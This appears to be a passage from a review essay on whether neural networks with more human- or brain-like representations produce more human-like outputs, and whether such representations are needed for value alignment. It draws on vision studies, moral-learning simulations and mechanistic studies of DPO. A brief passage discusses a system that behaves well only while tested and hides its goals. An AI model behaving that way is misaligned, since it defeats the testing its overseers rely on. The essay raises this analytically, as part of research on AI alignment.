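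It is less clear that the model "knows" the answer, as the paper's title suggests it does. Halawi and colleagues point out that high accuracy from a probe is often easy to achieve, because a classifier can find many patterns in high-dimensional activity. The probe also learns from answers that researchers have already labeled right or wrong, and the model's later layers may never use the pattern it finds. The logit lens is a stricter test because it uses the model's own readout.

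### How the difference arises

Comparing systems layer by layer can show where a match ends, but not why. At least three mechanisms could produce the results above, and more than one may operate at once.

Outputs can diverge because later layers amplify a small early difference, which the Lipschitz bound allows. *Recurrent neural network models reveal unified mechanisms generating event-related potentials* demonstrates this in a simulation of a sensory network connected to a "frontal" one. With strong, dense connections, the difference between the responses to unexpected and standard stimuli was 9.34 times as large in the frontal network as in the sensory one. With weak, sparse connections, the difference shrank.

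Yeshurun, Nguyen and Hasson also explain their results with altered words as amplification of early differences, but their synonym control shows that any amplification must be selective. Replacing "he" with "Martin" changes the sound more than replacing it with "she", and the synonyms produced relatively large differences in early auditory areas, but these differences did not grow in later regions. The size of an early mismatch is therefore a poor guide to whether the outputs will differ. The scans also cannot show that later regions magnify a difference they receive from auditory cortex, because those regions may instead respond to meanings that auditory cortex hardly represents.

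Another mechanism is context that enters after the stage the investigator recorded. The output then depends on the recorded representation z and on something else, c:

y = g(z, c)

If c differs, y can differ even when z is identical. In the Salinger study, c is the listener's memory of the introduction. In GPT-J, it is the false labels that late attention heads retrieve from earlier in the prompt. Halawi and colleagues suggest that the heads act late because the model has not computed whether each example is correct until then. This would explain why switching off late attention helped so much more than switching off the late MLPs. *Constructing and Forgetting Temporal Context in the Human Cerebral Cortex* found a similar order in the brain. When people heard the same material after different contexts, activity aligned fastest in sensory regions and took more than 10 seconds to align in some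 higher regions. If investigators had recorded c as well as z, the systems would not have counted as matching, so these cases show only that alignment in the recorded part of a system is not sufficient for aligned outputs.

The remaining mechanism is a biased readout, which receives the information it needs but gives too much weight to the wrong features. Suppose a readout adds a shape score to three times a texture score and outputs "cat" if the total is positive. A photograph of a cat that scores 1 on both gets a total of 4. A drawing of a cat that scores 1 for shape and −0.5 for texture gets −0.5, so the readout does not label it a cat. A readout that used only shape would label both pictures correctly.

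Singer and colleagues' retraining experiment is the best evidence for this mechanism, because accuracy on drawings recovered while the early layers stayed frozen. Their results with stylised images suggest that texture is part of the bias. But they retrained three convolutional layers of VGG-16 as well as the three final layers, so the retraining could have created new features for recognising drawings instead of only correcting the weight the network gave to existing features.

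## Whether closer representations make for closer outputs

A single counterexample disproves a claim of necessity or sufficiency, but systems with more similar representations may still tend to give more similar outputs, even if some pairs break the pattern. Correlational studies test for this tendency by checking whether, across many existing systems, those with more similar representations also have more similar outputs. Interventional studies change a system's representation and measure how its outputs change. A neuroscientist can use a correlation to predict how a network will behave from how well it matches the brain. But an engineer who wants to make a network answer more like a person by making its internal activity more human-like needs more than a correlation, because something else may cause both kinds of alignment.

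### Which measures track behaviour

*Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (Bo, Soni and colleagues, 2024) compared 19 vision models on 20 sets of images. Most of the models had been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, but some were untrained, with random weights. Seventeen sets showed ordinary objects, usually altered, such as silhouettes or noisy pictures. The other three were for the new tasks of recognising textures, flower species and faces.

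The researchers used eight measures to score how similar the last hidden layers were in each pair of models. To compare behaviour, they trained a new linear readout on each model's activity and compared the readouts' answers to held-out images, using error consistency and several other scores. They then checked how well each representational measure tracked behavioural similarity across the pairs.

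| Measure | Average correlation with behavioural similarity |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity | 0.30 |
| Canonical correlation | 0.22 |

The Procrustes score has a correlation of 0.70 with behavioural similarity, so it accounts for about half of the variation. Linear predictivity, which neuroscientists use widely, accounts for about a tenth. Bo and colleagues think this measure is too flexible, because it can predict an untrained network's activity well from a trained network's.

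Some of CKA's advantage probably comes from how the test defines "behaviour". Harvey and colleagues proved that linear CKA reflects the average agreement between two systems' best linear readouts, so it should do well when "behaviour" means the answers of newly trained linear readouts. The ranking might be different for the models' own outputs, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their results assume a particular kind of readout.

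The untrained networks also make the correlations hard to interpret. Suppose a measure gave 0.8 to every pair of trained networks and 0.2 to every pair with one trained and one untrained member. It would correlate strongly with behaviour across all the pairs without showing which trained networks behave most alike. Something like this may have happened in the study. The Procrustes scores for the two kinds of pair were 3.73 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 0.55 for linear predictivity. The behavioural scores also separated trained from untrained networks clearly, but hardly distinguished convolutional networks from transformers. The study is therefore good evidence that Procrustes distance and CKA detect large differences in behaviour, but weaker evidence that they can rank pairs of well-performing networks by how similarly they behave.

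### Larger training runs

As networks grow, their outputs can keep moving closer to those of primates after their representations have almost stopped doing so. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying their architecture, their size and the number of training images. For neural alignment, they fitted a linear map from each network's activity to recordings from monkeys' visual areas and tested it on held-out images. For behavioural alignment, they trained a classifier on each network's activity and checked whether it confused the same objects as primates did, using 240 images. They summarised the results with two curves, in which C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations:

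behavioural alignment = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neural alignment = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

| Operations used in training | Behavioural alignment on the curve | Neural alignment on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Between the last two rows, behavioural alignment rises by 0.15 and neural alignment by only 0.03. The behavioural curve tends towards a perfect score of 1, but halving the remaining gap takes about 100,000 times as much computation. Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested. They also found that the two measures differed before any training, when some convolutional networks already had fairly high neural alignment.

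In a follow-up, *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) extended the neural comparison to eight datasets. These covered electrode recordings from monkeys and recordings from people using functional MRI, magnetoencephalography and electroencephalography, which measures electrical activity at the scalp. Neural alignment levelled off in all eight datasets, and also under measures other than linear predictivity.

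Some of this levelling off may come from the measurement. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the linear map with more pairs of images and recordings, scores rose steadily, and this had a larger effect than anything else they varied. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves headed towards a perfect score. The height of a plateau therefore depends partly on how much brain data is available, and a low plateau doesn't prove that the network lacks what the brain represents. An average score over many neurons also can't rule out continued improvement in some small signal that behaviour depends on. It is safer to conclude that behavioural alignment can improve a lot while the usual neural scores barely change.

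*How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared many vision models and found that a model's performance on standard tests of recognizing unfamiliar kinds of images did not reliably indicate how well it reproduced activity in primate visual cortex. The only measure that predicted this match for naturalistic images was resistance to adversarial attacks, which are tiny, deliberate changes to an image that make a network misclassify it.

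### What a shared cause could explain

Training changes representations and outputs together, so the two can be correlated across networks even if neither kind of alignment produces the other. Here are four hypothetical networks:

| Network | Training images | Match to visual cortex | Match to people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 2 | Few | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | Many | 0.40 | 0.65 |
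| 4 | Many | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Across all four networks, similarity to the cortex and similarity to people's answers have a correlation of 0.81. But among networks with the same amount of training data, the one closer to the cortex is further from people's answers. An engineer who relied on the correlation and made network 3 more like the cortex might make its answers less human.

Gokce and Schrimpf's results suggest that real networks have a shared cause of this kind. Behavioural alignment rose almost in step with accuracy at classifying images, and neural alignment also rose before levelling off. People are good at recognising objects, so a network that gets better at it will usually agree with them more, whatever its internal activity looks like. More training images could both improve accuracy and give the network features that happen to resemble those in the cortex.

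The shared cause may lie outside the networks. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* broke down the representations of 162 models into separate dimensions and measured how widely other models shared each one. Models with more widely shared dimensions better predicted activity in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex (r = 0.74). The paper proposes that these dimensions reflect the visual world, which shapes both brains and networks.

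Making a model's outputs more like people's can also make its representations more like theirs. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes Centaur, a version of the language model Llama that researchers trained only to match human behaviour. They used its internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people who each made 300 choices in a decision task. Centaur's activity predicted the scans consistently better than the original Llama's did, even though its training data included neither brain activity nor the stories that framed the task.

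Comparing networks of equal accuracy would rule out accuracy as a shared cause of similar representations and similar outputs, but other shared causes could remain. Deliberately changing the representation is therefore a better test.

### Training networks towards monkey cortex

In *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment* (2022), Dapello, Kar and colleagues fine-tuned networks to make the activity of a late layer more similar to electrode recordings from the inferotemporal cortex of six macaques. They used a similarity score based on CKA and preserved the networks' accuracy at recognising objects. By varying the training conditions, they produced a set of networks with different degrees of similarity to the cortex.

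MIT News' *When computer vision works more like a brain* describes a comparison of a network trained this way with one of similar size trained without brain data. The layer trained on brain data matched the cortex better, even on new images and in a monkey that had contributed no training data. The network's answers also became more human-like, in that it tended to classify an image correctly when people did and to fail when they failed. It resisted adversarial attacks better too, although stronger attacks still fooled it.

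Dapello and colleagues found that, across all the networks, those most similar to monkey cortex agreed best with people. The improvements carried over to images in a different style, but not to kinds of object missing from the brain data.

This is the strongest evidence in the section that making a representation more brain-like can make outputs more human-like. The recordings came from monkeys looking at pictures, so the networks had no human answers to copy. But the failure on new kinds of object suggests that the networks' vision did not become more primate-like in general. They may have learned only how the cortex responds to the kinds of object in the recordings. The correlation across the set is also less conclusive than the comparison with the ordinary network, because the training conditions varied too, and a condition could have improved the match to the cortex and the answers independently.

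Other teams have tried similar training, often to make networks more robust. *Monkey upload* describes training a network's representations to resemble those in three stages of macaque visual cortex at once. Several previous studies had used only the earliest stage. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* found that guiding networks with neural data improves their resistance to adversarial attacks. But greater robustness doesn't necessarily bring closer agreement with people, because a network can withstand an attack and still make mistakes that no person would make. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* notes that studies of error consistency still find that robust models and people fail on different images.

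Gokce and colleagues' own attempt to train networks on brain data had a much smaller effect. They alternated between batches of brain recordings and batches of ordinary ImageNet photographs. In a small vision transformer, average neural alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks showed the same pattern. The researchers confirmed the gain in alignment against a control in which they shuffled which recording went with which image, and the gain usually carried over to other brain datasets. The loss of accuracy shows that moving a representation towards the brain can make some outputs worse, although the networks may not have agreed with people any less, because people make mistakes too.

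A higher overall similarity score can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Teaching CORnet human fMRI representations* trained a network on scans of people's brains and compared how strongly the network encoded 49 properties of objects before and after training. It encoded properties related to food and electronics more strongly afterward, and those related to animals more weakly. A task that depends on telling animals apart might therefore gain nothing from a representation that is closer to the human brain on average.

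### Training on human similarity judgments

Similarity judgments are much cheaper to collect than brain recordings. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, 2023) used the THINGS odd-one-out choices to fit a linear map to each network's representation, so that distances between the mapped images would better predict people's choices. The networks' weights were left unchanged.

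Fitting the map to the choices alone disrupted the relations between similar images and made the representation less useful for other tasks. A second version added a training term that preserved those relations while the map rearranged the broad categories. The resulting representations were considerably better than the originals for learning new classes from a few examples and for spotting anomalous images. A closer match to human judgments therefore helped or harmed performance depending on what else the map changed.

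A linear map can help because there are few labelled examples, even though a linear readout could have included the same map. Suppose a representation has one number for the kind of object (1 for a cat, −1 for a truck) and another for the brightness of the background (3 for bright, −3 for dark). A simple readout has two labelled examples, a cat on a dark background and a truck on a bright one, and gives each new picture the label of the nearer example.

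| New picture: a cat on a bright background | Distance to the labelled cat | Distance to the labelled truck | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 6 | 2 | Truck |
| Brightness divided by ten | 0.6 | 2 | Cat |

Dividing the brightness by ten removes no information. With thousands of labelled pictures, a trained readout would learn to ignore brightness in either version, and the advantage would disappear. People's odd-one-out choices indicate which differences matter to them, so a map fitted to those choices can shrink the differences that rarely do. Shrinking them helps when the new task also depends on the kind of object, but would hurt if the task were to sort pictures by brightness.

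In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate human similarity judgments, then used it to fine-tune pretrained vision models. The fine-tuned models predicted human judgments better, from fine distinctions between similar things to broad ones between categories, and better reflected people's uncertainty. They also generalised better on standard machine-learning tasks and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of image.

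The behavioural improvements were on similarity tasks, the kind of output the teacher had learned to imitate. The better performance on machine-learning tasks is more surprising, but it means more correct answers, and a network can become more accurate without making the same mistakes as people. Neither result shows that the models would now misname the same pictures that people misname.

In simulations by Avitan and Golan, the best-fitting model was often the wrong one, which is another reason for caution. Avitan and Golan don't think researchers should stop fitting models to human data, because even a model that processes images much as people do is unlikely to match them completely without adjustment. But when a model has been trained on human choices, its better predictions of human choices are poor evidence about what happens inside the model or the human brain.

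### Learning from few examples

Models whose representations are more aligned with people's do not always perform better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 vision models and found a U-shaped relationship, in which models with high or low alignment learned better from a few examples than those in between. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this from a mathematical analysis of how much one system can learn from another whose representation differs from its own.

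A simplified case shows how a U-shape can arise. Suppose a learner and a teacher each answer yes-or-no questions about which of two pictures is more like a third, and they agree on a share p of the questions. If the two answers are equally common, the learner's answer provides this many bits of information about the teacher's:

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is zero when p is 0.5 and about 0.53 when p is 0.9 or 0.1. Someone who knows that the learner disagrees with the teacher 90% of the time can reverse its answers. Real vision models probably do not disagree with people this systematically, so the example illustrates the shape of the curve better than it explains why particular models with low alignment do well.

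The most highly aligned models were also more robust to naturally misleading images and to changes in the kind of image. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for learning well from limited data. "Sufficient" here describes a tendency among the models they tested. Their study is correlational because they compared existing models and did not change any model's alignment. If the relationship were causal, making a model with low alignment more human-like might make it worse before making it better.

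### What else the trials change

Training a network on human similarity judgments does not isolate the effect of its representations, because each judgment is also an example of human behaviour. If a network trained on millions of human odd-one-out choices then makes more human-like choices, this shows that it can learn from examples. Its representations had to change, because its choices are calculated from distances between representations, but the training worked by correcting the outputs.

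In the 2023 study by Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues, the representation had changed only when recorded after the linear map. Before the map it was exactly the same, and the map then counts as the first step of a new readout. The experiment can therefore be taken as evidence about either the representation or the readout.

Monkey recordings avoid some of this problem because they contain no human answers, but they still carry information about behaviour. Dapello and colleagues chose the inferotemporal cortex because earlier research had shown that activity there very accurately predicts how primates recognise objects. A useful control would be to train a second network on monkeys' or people's answers to the same pictures, without any recordings. If it became just as human-like, the recordings would have contributed nothing beyond the behaviour they predict. If the network trained on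 recordings did better, especially on new kinds of object, there would be much stronger evidence that the representation itself has an effect.

Changes in the readout can also affect the outputs. Dapello and colleagues fine-tuned their networks end to end while preserving their accuracy, so the later layers could adapt to the new representation. In the tests of learning from few examples, a new readout has to learn each task. If an experimenter instead froze everything after the altered layer, any change in the answers would have to come from that layer's activity.

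Even with a frozen readout, making two representations more similar has no single effect on outputs, because there are many ways to do it. In the earlier example with cats and cars, dividing the activity of network B's first unit by ten raises B's CKA with network A from 0.71 to 1. If an engineer also multiplies the readout's weights for that unit by ten, every answer stays the same. If the readout stays frozen, some answers may change, but not necessarily toward A's. Davari and colleagues also changed trained networks' CKA scores drastically with little effect on accuracy. Dapello and colleagues' method made outputs more human-like, but another method that raised the same similarity score by the same amount might not.

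## Whether acting on human values requires human-like representations

The experiments with brain recordings and similarity judgments mostly tested whether networks recognise or compare things as people do. Some researchers argue that human-like representations also matter for value alignment, because a system that understands the world differently from people may misjudge what they want.

### The argument from learning

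In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) proposed that representational alignment with people is necessary, though not sufficient, for value alignment. They have since softened the claim and now describe representational alignment as a "helpful (although not sufficient) factor".

One study argues for human-like representations because people can give a system feedback on only a few of the actions it might take. The system has to estimate how people would judge the rest, and it does so by assigning similar judgments to actions it represents as similar. If its similarities differ from people's, it will extend approval to the wrong actions. Two of the actions in the study were to stop bringing wine to a friend's game nights because he is a recovering alcoholic, and to refuse your brother a birthday gift because he ate the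 last candy bar. Both withhold something from someone close, and a system that represented them as nearly the same might learn from approval of the first that the second is acceptable too.

In a simulation, an agent repeatedly chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 50. Each action had an invented morality score, m, between −3 and 3, and choosing it earned a reward close to that score. The agent predicted the reward for an untried action from its similarity to actions it had tried. Wynn and colleagues supplied the similarities:

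similarity of actions i and j = 6 − |mᵢ − mⱼ|

They degraded this representation by replacing the scores of up to 50 actions with random numbers and recalculating the similarities, while the rewards still followed the true scores. They measured representational alignment as the rank correlation between the degraded similarities and the originals. Across more than 2,300 runs, agents with better-aligned similarities earned more reward and took fewer immoral actions while learning. For one type of agent, alignment had a correlation of 0.75 with average reward and −0.80 with the number of immoral actions.

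This result was almost guaranteed, because the similarities came from the scores the agent had to learn. Suppose saving a life scores 3, walking a neighbour's dog scores 1 and stealing a wallet scores −2. The similarities to saving a life are 4 for walking the dog and 1 for stealing the wallet. Subtracting 3 from each gives 1 and −2, which are the correct scores. Replacing scores with random numbers therefore made the agent's representations less human and also removed the answers from the similarities.

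Wynn and colleagues also ran an agent that learned about each action separately, without using similarities between actions. It did worse than the well-aligned agents but better than the badly aligned ones. This is evidence that using the wrong similarities can be worse than using none, but it doesn't show that an agent needs human-like ones to learn at all.

### Real actions and human ratings

A more realistic experiment used 50 written actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a coffee. In the fullest version of the study, 200 people rated how similar pairs of actions were, and another 200 rated the actions on one of ten qualities, such as morality or honesty. The agents now took their similarities from various language models. Each agent first chose among some of the actions with feedback, then among others it had never tried. The table gives the correlation between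 how closely an agent's similarities matched people's and the average rating of the actions it chose.

| Quality to learn | Actions with feedback | New actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.24 |

For eight of the ten qualities, human-like similarities mattered more on new actions. Difficulty was the clearest exception, which Wynn and colleagues suggest may be because what is difficult varies widely from person to person. The agents with more human-like similarities also took slightly more immoral actions while learning morality. Wynn and colleagues found that these extra actions were only just past the cutoff for immorality, and that the same agents took far fewer severely immoral actions.

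Moving each language model's similarities gradually towards people's improved the agents for every model. Because this changes the representation directly, it is better evidence than a correlation across existing models. But people's similarity ratings probably contain moral judgments. Someone may rate stealing a quarter and refusing to pay a taxi driver as similar partly because both are wrong. The agents may therefore have improved because they received more information about morality, not because their representation of the actions became more human-like in general.

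In a control experiment that fits this explanation, Wynn and colleagues built a table in which similarity depended only on the length of the descriptions. Agents learning morality with this table chose new actions with an average rating of 52 out of 100, compared with 71 for agents with the human table. But when the task was to choose long descriptions, agents with the length table did better during learning, scoring 80 compared with 70. Agents apparently benefit from similarities that reflect what they have to learn. If so, the best table for learning morality would not be very human-like, because it would contain only moral similarities and ignore most of what people notice about an action.

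Some of their other results are evidence against strict necessity. An agent that used similarities from GPT-3.5 did well, although these had a correlation of only 0.15 with people's. In a separate test, nine language models chose actions directly, and most averaged fewer than one immoral action during learning. GPT-4 had the most human-like similarity ratings of the models listed, but their correlation with people's was only 0.40. Wynn and colleagues think the task was too easy for models that already had extensive training on human preferences. The models' similarity ratings, like people's, are also only indirect evidence about internal representations.

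### Inferring what someone wants

A system may also have to work out what people value by watching them. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that it cannot do this reliably without considering the concepts people use. Someone who stands in a bike lane probably hasn't noticed it, but an observer who assumes they have noticed might conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

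Their main example is Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. She doesn't know it's unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Standard inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring goals from behaviour, makes this assumption. Rane and colleagues' alternative estimates Alice's preferences, R, together with her understanding of how the town works, T′, from her route, ζ:

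P(R, T′ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T′) P(R, T′)

They tested both methods on simulated routes through three mazes. In one scenario, the walker preferred the first of two goals but didn't know about the shortcuts. It reached that goal in the one maze where an open path led there, and went to the other goal in the remaining two. Only that preference, combined with not knowing about the shortcuts, explains all three routes, and the new method inferred both. The standard method in effect counted visits and confidently picked the wrong goal.

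Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the cost of the standard assumption. If T is how the town really works, the difference in total reward between behaviour learned by the two methods is at most

γ × largest reward × largest mismatch between T and T′ / (1 − γ)²

where γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a largest reward of 1 and a mismatch of 0.1, the limit is 9, on a scale where total reward can range from −10 to 10. An upper limit shows only that the loss could be large, so the mazes are the evidence that an observer can actually go wrong.

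Of 100 people who watched the same routes, 70% identified the walker's preference in the difficult scenario and at least 98% did in each of the other three. Their answers correlated more strongly with the new method's (0.97) than with the standard method's (0.76), but a comparison across only four scenarios is weak evidence.

The experiment by Rane and colleagues supports the claim that a system needs to model people's concepts when it infers their values from behaviour. They describe the result as showing that machines must align their representations with people's, but it gives no reason to think that a system's own activity must resemble people's on a measure such as RSA. The successful observer represents both that the building is unlocked and that Alice doesn't know this. If it represented the town only as she does, it couldn't recognise her mistake. People can also sometimes correct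 a wrong inference by saying what they want.

*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people and AI systems must share concepts before anyone can try to align their values. Learning human concepts may in turn depend on values, as the title of the essay *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values* asserts. The essay discusses a proposal to teach AI systems human concepts through "value-neutral" questions, such as whether a diamond is on its pedestal, and to leave value judgments to people. Many concepts are harder to separate from values. For example, whether a drug that erases a painful memory has "harmed" someone depends partly on what people care about. If values and concepts depend on each other, a system may have to learn them together.

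### The behaviourist reply

Behaviourists about AI values think a system's internals matter much less. They hold that its values consist of its learned reward function and its behaviour, and that asking whether it "truly" cares about people adds nothing testable. They think developers should train the behaviour they want and check it in as many situations as possible.

One objection is that infinitely many reward functions fit any set of human ratings, and most of them would produce terrible behaviour in other situations. Behaviourists reply that this would rule out all learning from examples, since infinitely many rules fit any data. Networks learn anyway because their training favours simple rules, and human writing contains a great deal about right and wrong. This reply answers the claim that value alignment is nearly impossible well, but it doesn't establish that rules that are simple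 for a network will agree with human values in new situations. Some image classifiers, for example, learn simple rules that fit their training data but rely on texture where people rely on shape.

Behaviourism has more trouble with deception, because a system that behaves well only while people are testing it would pass every test. A behaviourist can accept that developers should therefore examine the system's parts, especially whatever part evaluates possible outcomes. But the developers would be looking for hidden goals, and a system could have no hidden goals even if it didn't represent the world as people do.

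### Training that changes outputs more than weights

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) showed that training may need to change only a little inside a model to improve its behaviour. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, they used direct preference optimization (DPO) on GPT-2 medium, already an old and small model at the time. DPO gives a model pairs of continuations for the same text and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Here, one continuation in each pair was toxic and the other wasn't. An automated tool then scored the model's responses to 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit extremely toxic text.

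| Version of GPT-2 | Toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 |
| After DPO | 0.208 |
| After DPO, with seven neurons amplified | 0.458 |

Certain neurons in GPT-2 make insults and swear words more likely when they activate. Training more than halved the model's toxicity, yet every set of weights kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means no change in direction. The neurons hardly changed, but the activity reaching them shifted so that they activated less. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the input weights of seven of these neurons by ten, the toxicity returned.

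The representations did change, because many small weight changes added up to a consistent shift in activity. As with VGG-16's drawings, RSA would barely detect such a uniform shift.

Later work confirmed that DPO barely changes the weights but revised the explanation of how it reduces toxicity. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, studied GPT-2 and three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each original model, they set the activity of the toxic neurons to what it was after DPO. This produced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the reduction came from small shifts across all the neurons in the MLP layers. About half of these neurons shifted towards toxicity and half away from it, but the net effect was a reduction. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) describes a method that changes how a model expresses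 preferences by adjusting its hidden activity as it runs, without changing its weights.

Training methods also differ in what they do inside a model. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, applied six preference-training methods to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On one of them, a Qwen model, five methods produced scores between 7.28 and 7.39 out of 10 on a general benchmark. Inside the model, KTO and GRPO made preferred and rejected answers easier for a linear classifier to separate, DPO made them harder to separate, and the other two methods left the model's internal geometry largely unchanged. The model had scored 7.35 before this training, so the benchmark was barely sensitive to it.

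None of these studies compared the models' representations with people's. Someone who thinks human-like representations are necessary could argue that GPT-2's were already human-like enough before DPO, because it had learned from human text. The results are stronger evidence against the narrower claim that developers must make a model's representations more human-like to improve its behavior.

### Tested inputs and new ones

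Human-like representations aren't necessary for good behaviour on tested inputs. A program could store people's ratings of Wynn and colleagues' 50 actions and always pick the highest-rated one available, without representing anything about what the actions mean.

A stored list covering fifty actions would be useless for a fifty-first, so human-like representations are more plausibly necessary for good behaviour on new inputs than on a fixed set. A system that acts well everywhere must logically represent two situations differently if they call for different actions. But it can arrange those representations in any geometry and make other distinctions that people never notice, so this requirement is much weaker than matching human representations.

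Learning from limited feedback is harder, because the way a model's representations are arranged then affects which lessons carry over to new cases. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small add-on that improves a model's answers by turning interpretable features of its activity up or down. The add-on relied disproportionately on features for style and formatting, and less on features for concepts such as honesty. If well-formatted answers are usually better in training, a model that has learned to value formatting will look well aligned until someone asks a question where a well-formatted answer is false.

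The best recent evidence on how training a model on one value affects its other values comes from Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*. They trained four language models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. They then tested each trained model on 66 values, in scenarios where two values conflicted. They measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and the maximum of 1 was closed by training, so a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gave a result of 0.5.

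Liu and colleagues tried to predict these effects before training. For each value, one method took the average difference in a model's activity between responses that supported the value and responses that opposed it. Values with similar differences tended to affect each other more. The best methods based on internal activity had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for the similarity of the values' written descriptions. The highest correlation any such method could reach was about 0.89. They also trained a model on 64 sets of six values. The more similar the representations of the values in a set, the better the model kept to those values after the researchers added a message to the conversation that violated them (a correlation of 0.43).

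These results are good evidence that a model's own representations help determine how it will behave in new situations. They don't show that the representations need to be human-like, because Liu and colleagues didn't compare them with people's. The poor result for written descriptions also doesn't show that human similarity judgments would predict badly, because the text model used to compare the descriptions gave similarities between actions that had a correlation of only 0.20 with people's when Wynn and colleagues tested it.

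Human-like representations probably help good behaviour generalise to new inputs, at least when feedback is scarce and people's similarity judgments reflect the value in question. Nobody has shown that such representations are necessary. A direct test would compare systems that behave equally well on familiar cases but differ in how human-like their representations are. It would also need cases that are less familiar than another 25 everyday actions, since some narrow training makes models behave harmfully in largely unrelated situations.

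### Knowing people's values without acting on them

A system can also represent human values accurately without acting on them. Lee and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last layer of GPT-2, before the model had any preference training, and the classifier distinguished toxic from harmless comments with 94% accuracy. The same model readily produced toxic text. A classifier's high accuracy doesn't prove that the model uses the information, but the researchers could also use this classifier to steer GPT-2 away from toxicity or towards it. Subtracting the classifier's direction from the model's activity cut its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. They used the same classifier to push GPT-2 towards toxicity when they created the toxic examples for preference training (DPO).

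In Wynn and colleagues' simulation, the similarity between two actions depends only on the size of the difference between their morality scores. The similarities therefore stay the same if every score changes sign, so that saving a life scores −3 and stealing a wallet scores 2. If the rewards favoured the worst actions, an agent with a perfect similarity table would learn to choose them as quickly as it would learn to choose the best ones when the rewards favoured those.

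Understanding people's values can make it easier to exploit those people. An observer might work out that Alice wants to reach the bakery and doesn't know she could take a shortcut through an unlocked building. It could then tell her about the shortcut or charge her for directions.

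## Comparing representations to find the cause of a wrong output

A linear classifier could recognise toxic comments from GPT-2's activity while GPT-2 wrote toxic text, so finding information inside a model doesn't explain the model's answers. Comparing two systems can explain more. If they give different outputs for the same input, then at any given stage their representations, their readouts or both must differ, provided that the recording includes everything the later stages use. A difference between the systems may not be the cause, though, because many differences have no effect on the answer.

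### From the inference to a procedure

An investigator can turn the inference into four steps:

1. Choose inputs on which the two systems' outputs differ, and similar inputs on which they agree.
2. Compare the systems' representations of these inputs, stage by stage.
3. Find the earliest stage at which the representations differ.
4. Intervene there, by swapping in the other system's activity, stitching the two systems together or retraining one part, and check whether the output changes.

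Suppose a bank updates its loan approval program, and the new version rejects an applicant whom the old one approved. The applicant has an income of 5 units and a debt of 2 units.

| Stage | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income 5, debt 2 | Income 5, debt 2, postcode 7 |
| 2 | Score: 5 − 2 = 3 | Score: 5 − (3 × 2) = −1 |
| Output | Approve | Reject |

The earliest difference is the postcode at stage 1. But if the investigator erases it, making stage 1 the same as in the old version, the new version still rejects the applicant. Replacing the new score of −1 with the old score of 3 changes the answer to "approve". The postcode therefore didn't cause the rejection, and the fault is in the step between the two stages, which now counts debt three times. The fourth step of the procedure distinguishes this fault from the postcode difference.

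When the systems are two versions of one network, a search like this always finds at least one layer where a difference between them affects the answer. Swapping activity at the network's input changes nothing, because both versions receive the same input. Swapping at the network's output copies the right answer. There must therefore be at least one layer for which swapping its input leaves the answer wrong and swapping its output corrects it. That layer must compute something different in the two versions.

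Networks trained separately are harder to test because their units don't correspond, so the investigator has to train a connector between them. In the stitched colour and digit networks, a connector succeeded even though the networks used different evidence. Retraining one part of a network is also less precise than swapping, because the part may learn something new. VGG-16's late layers may have done so when Singer and colleagues retrained them on drawings.

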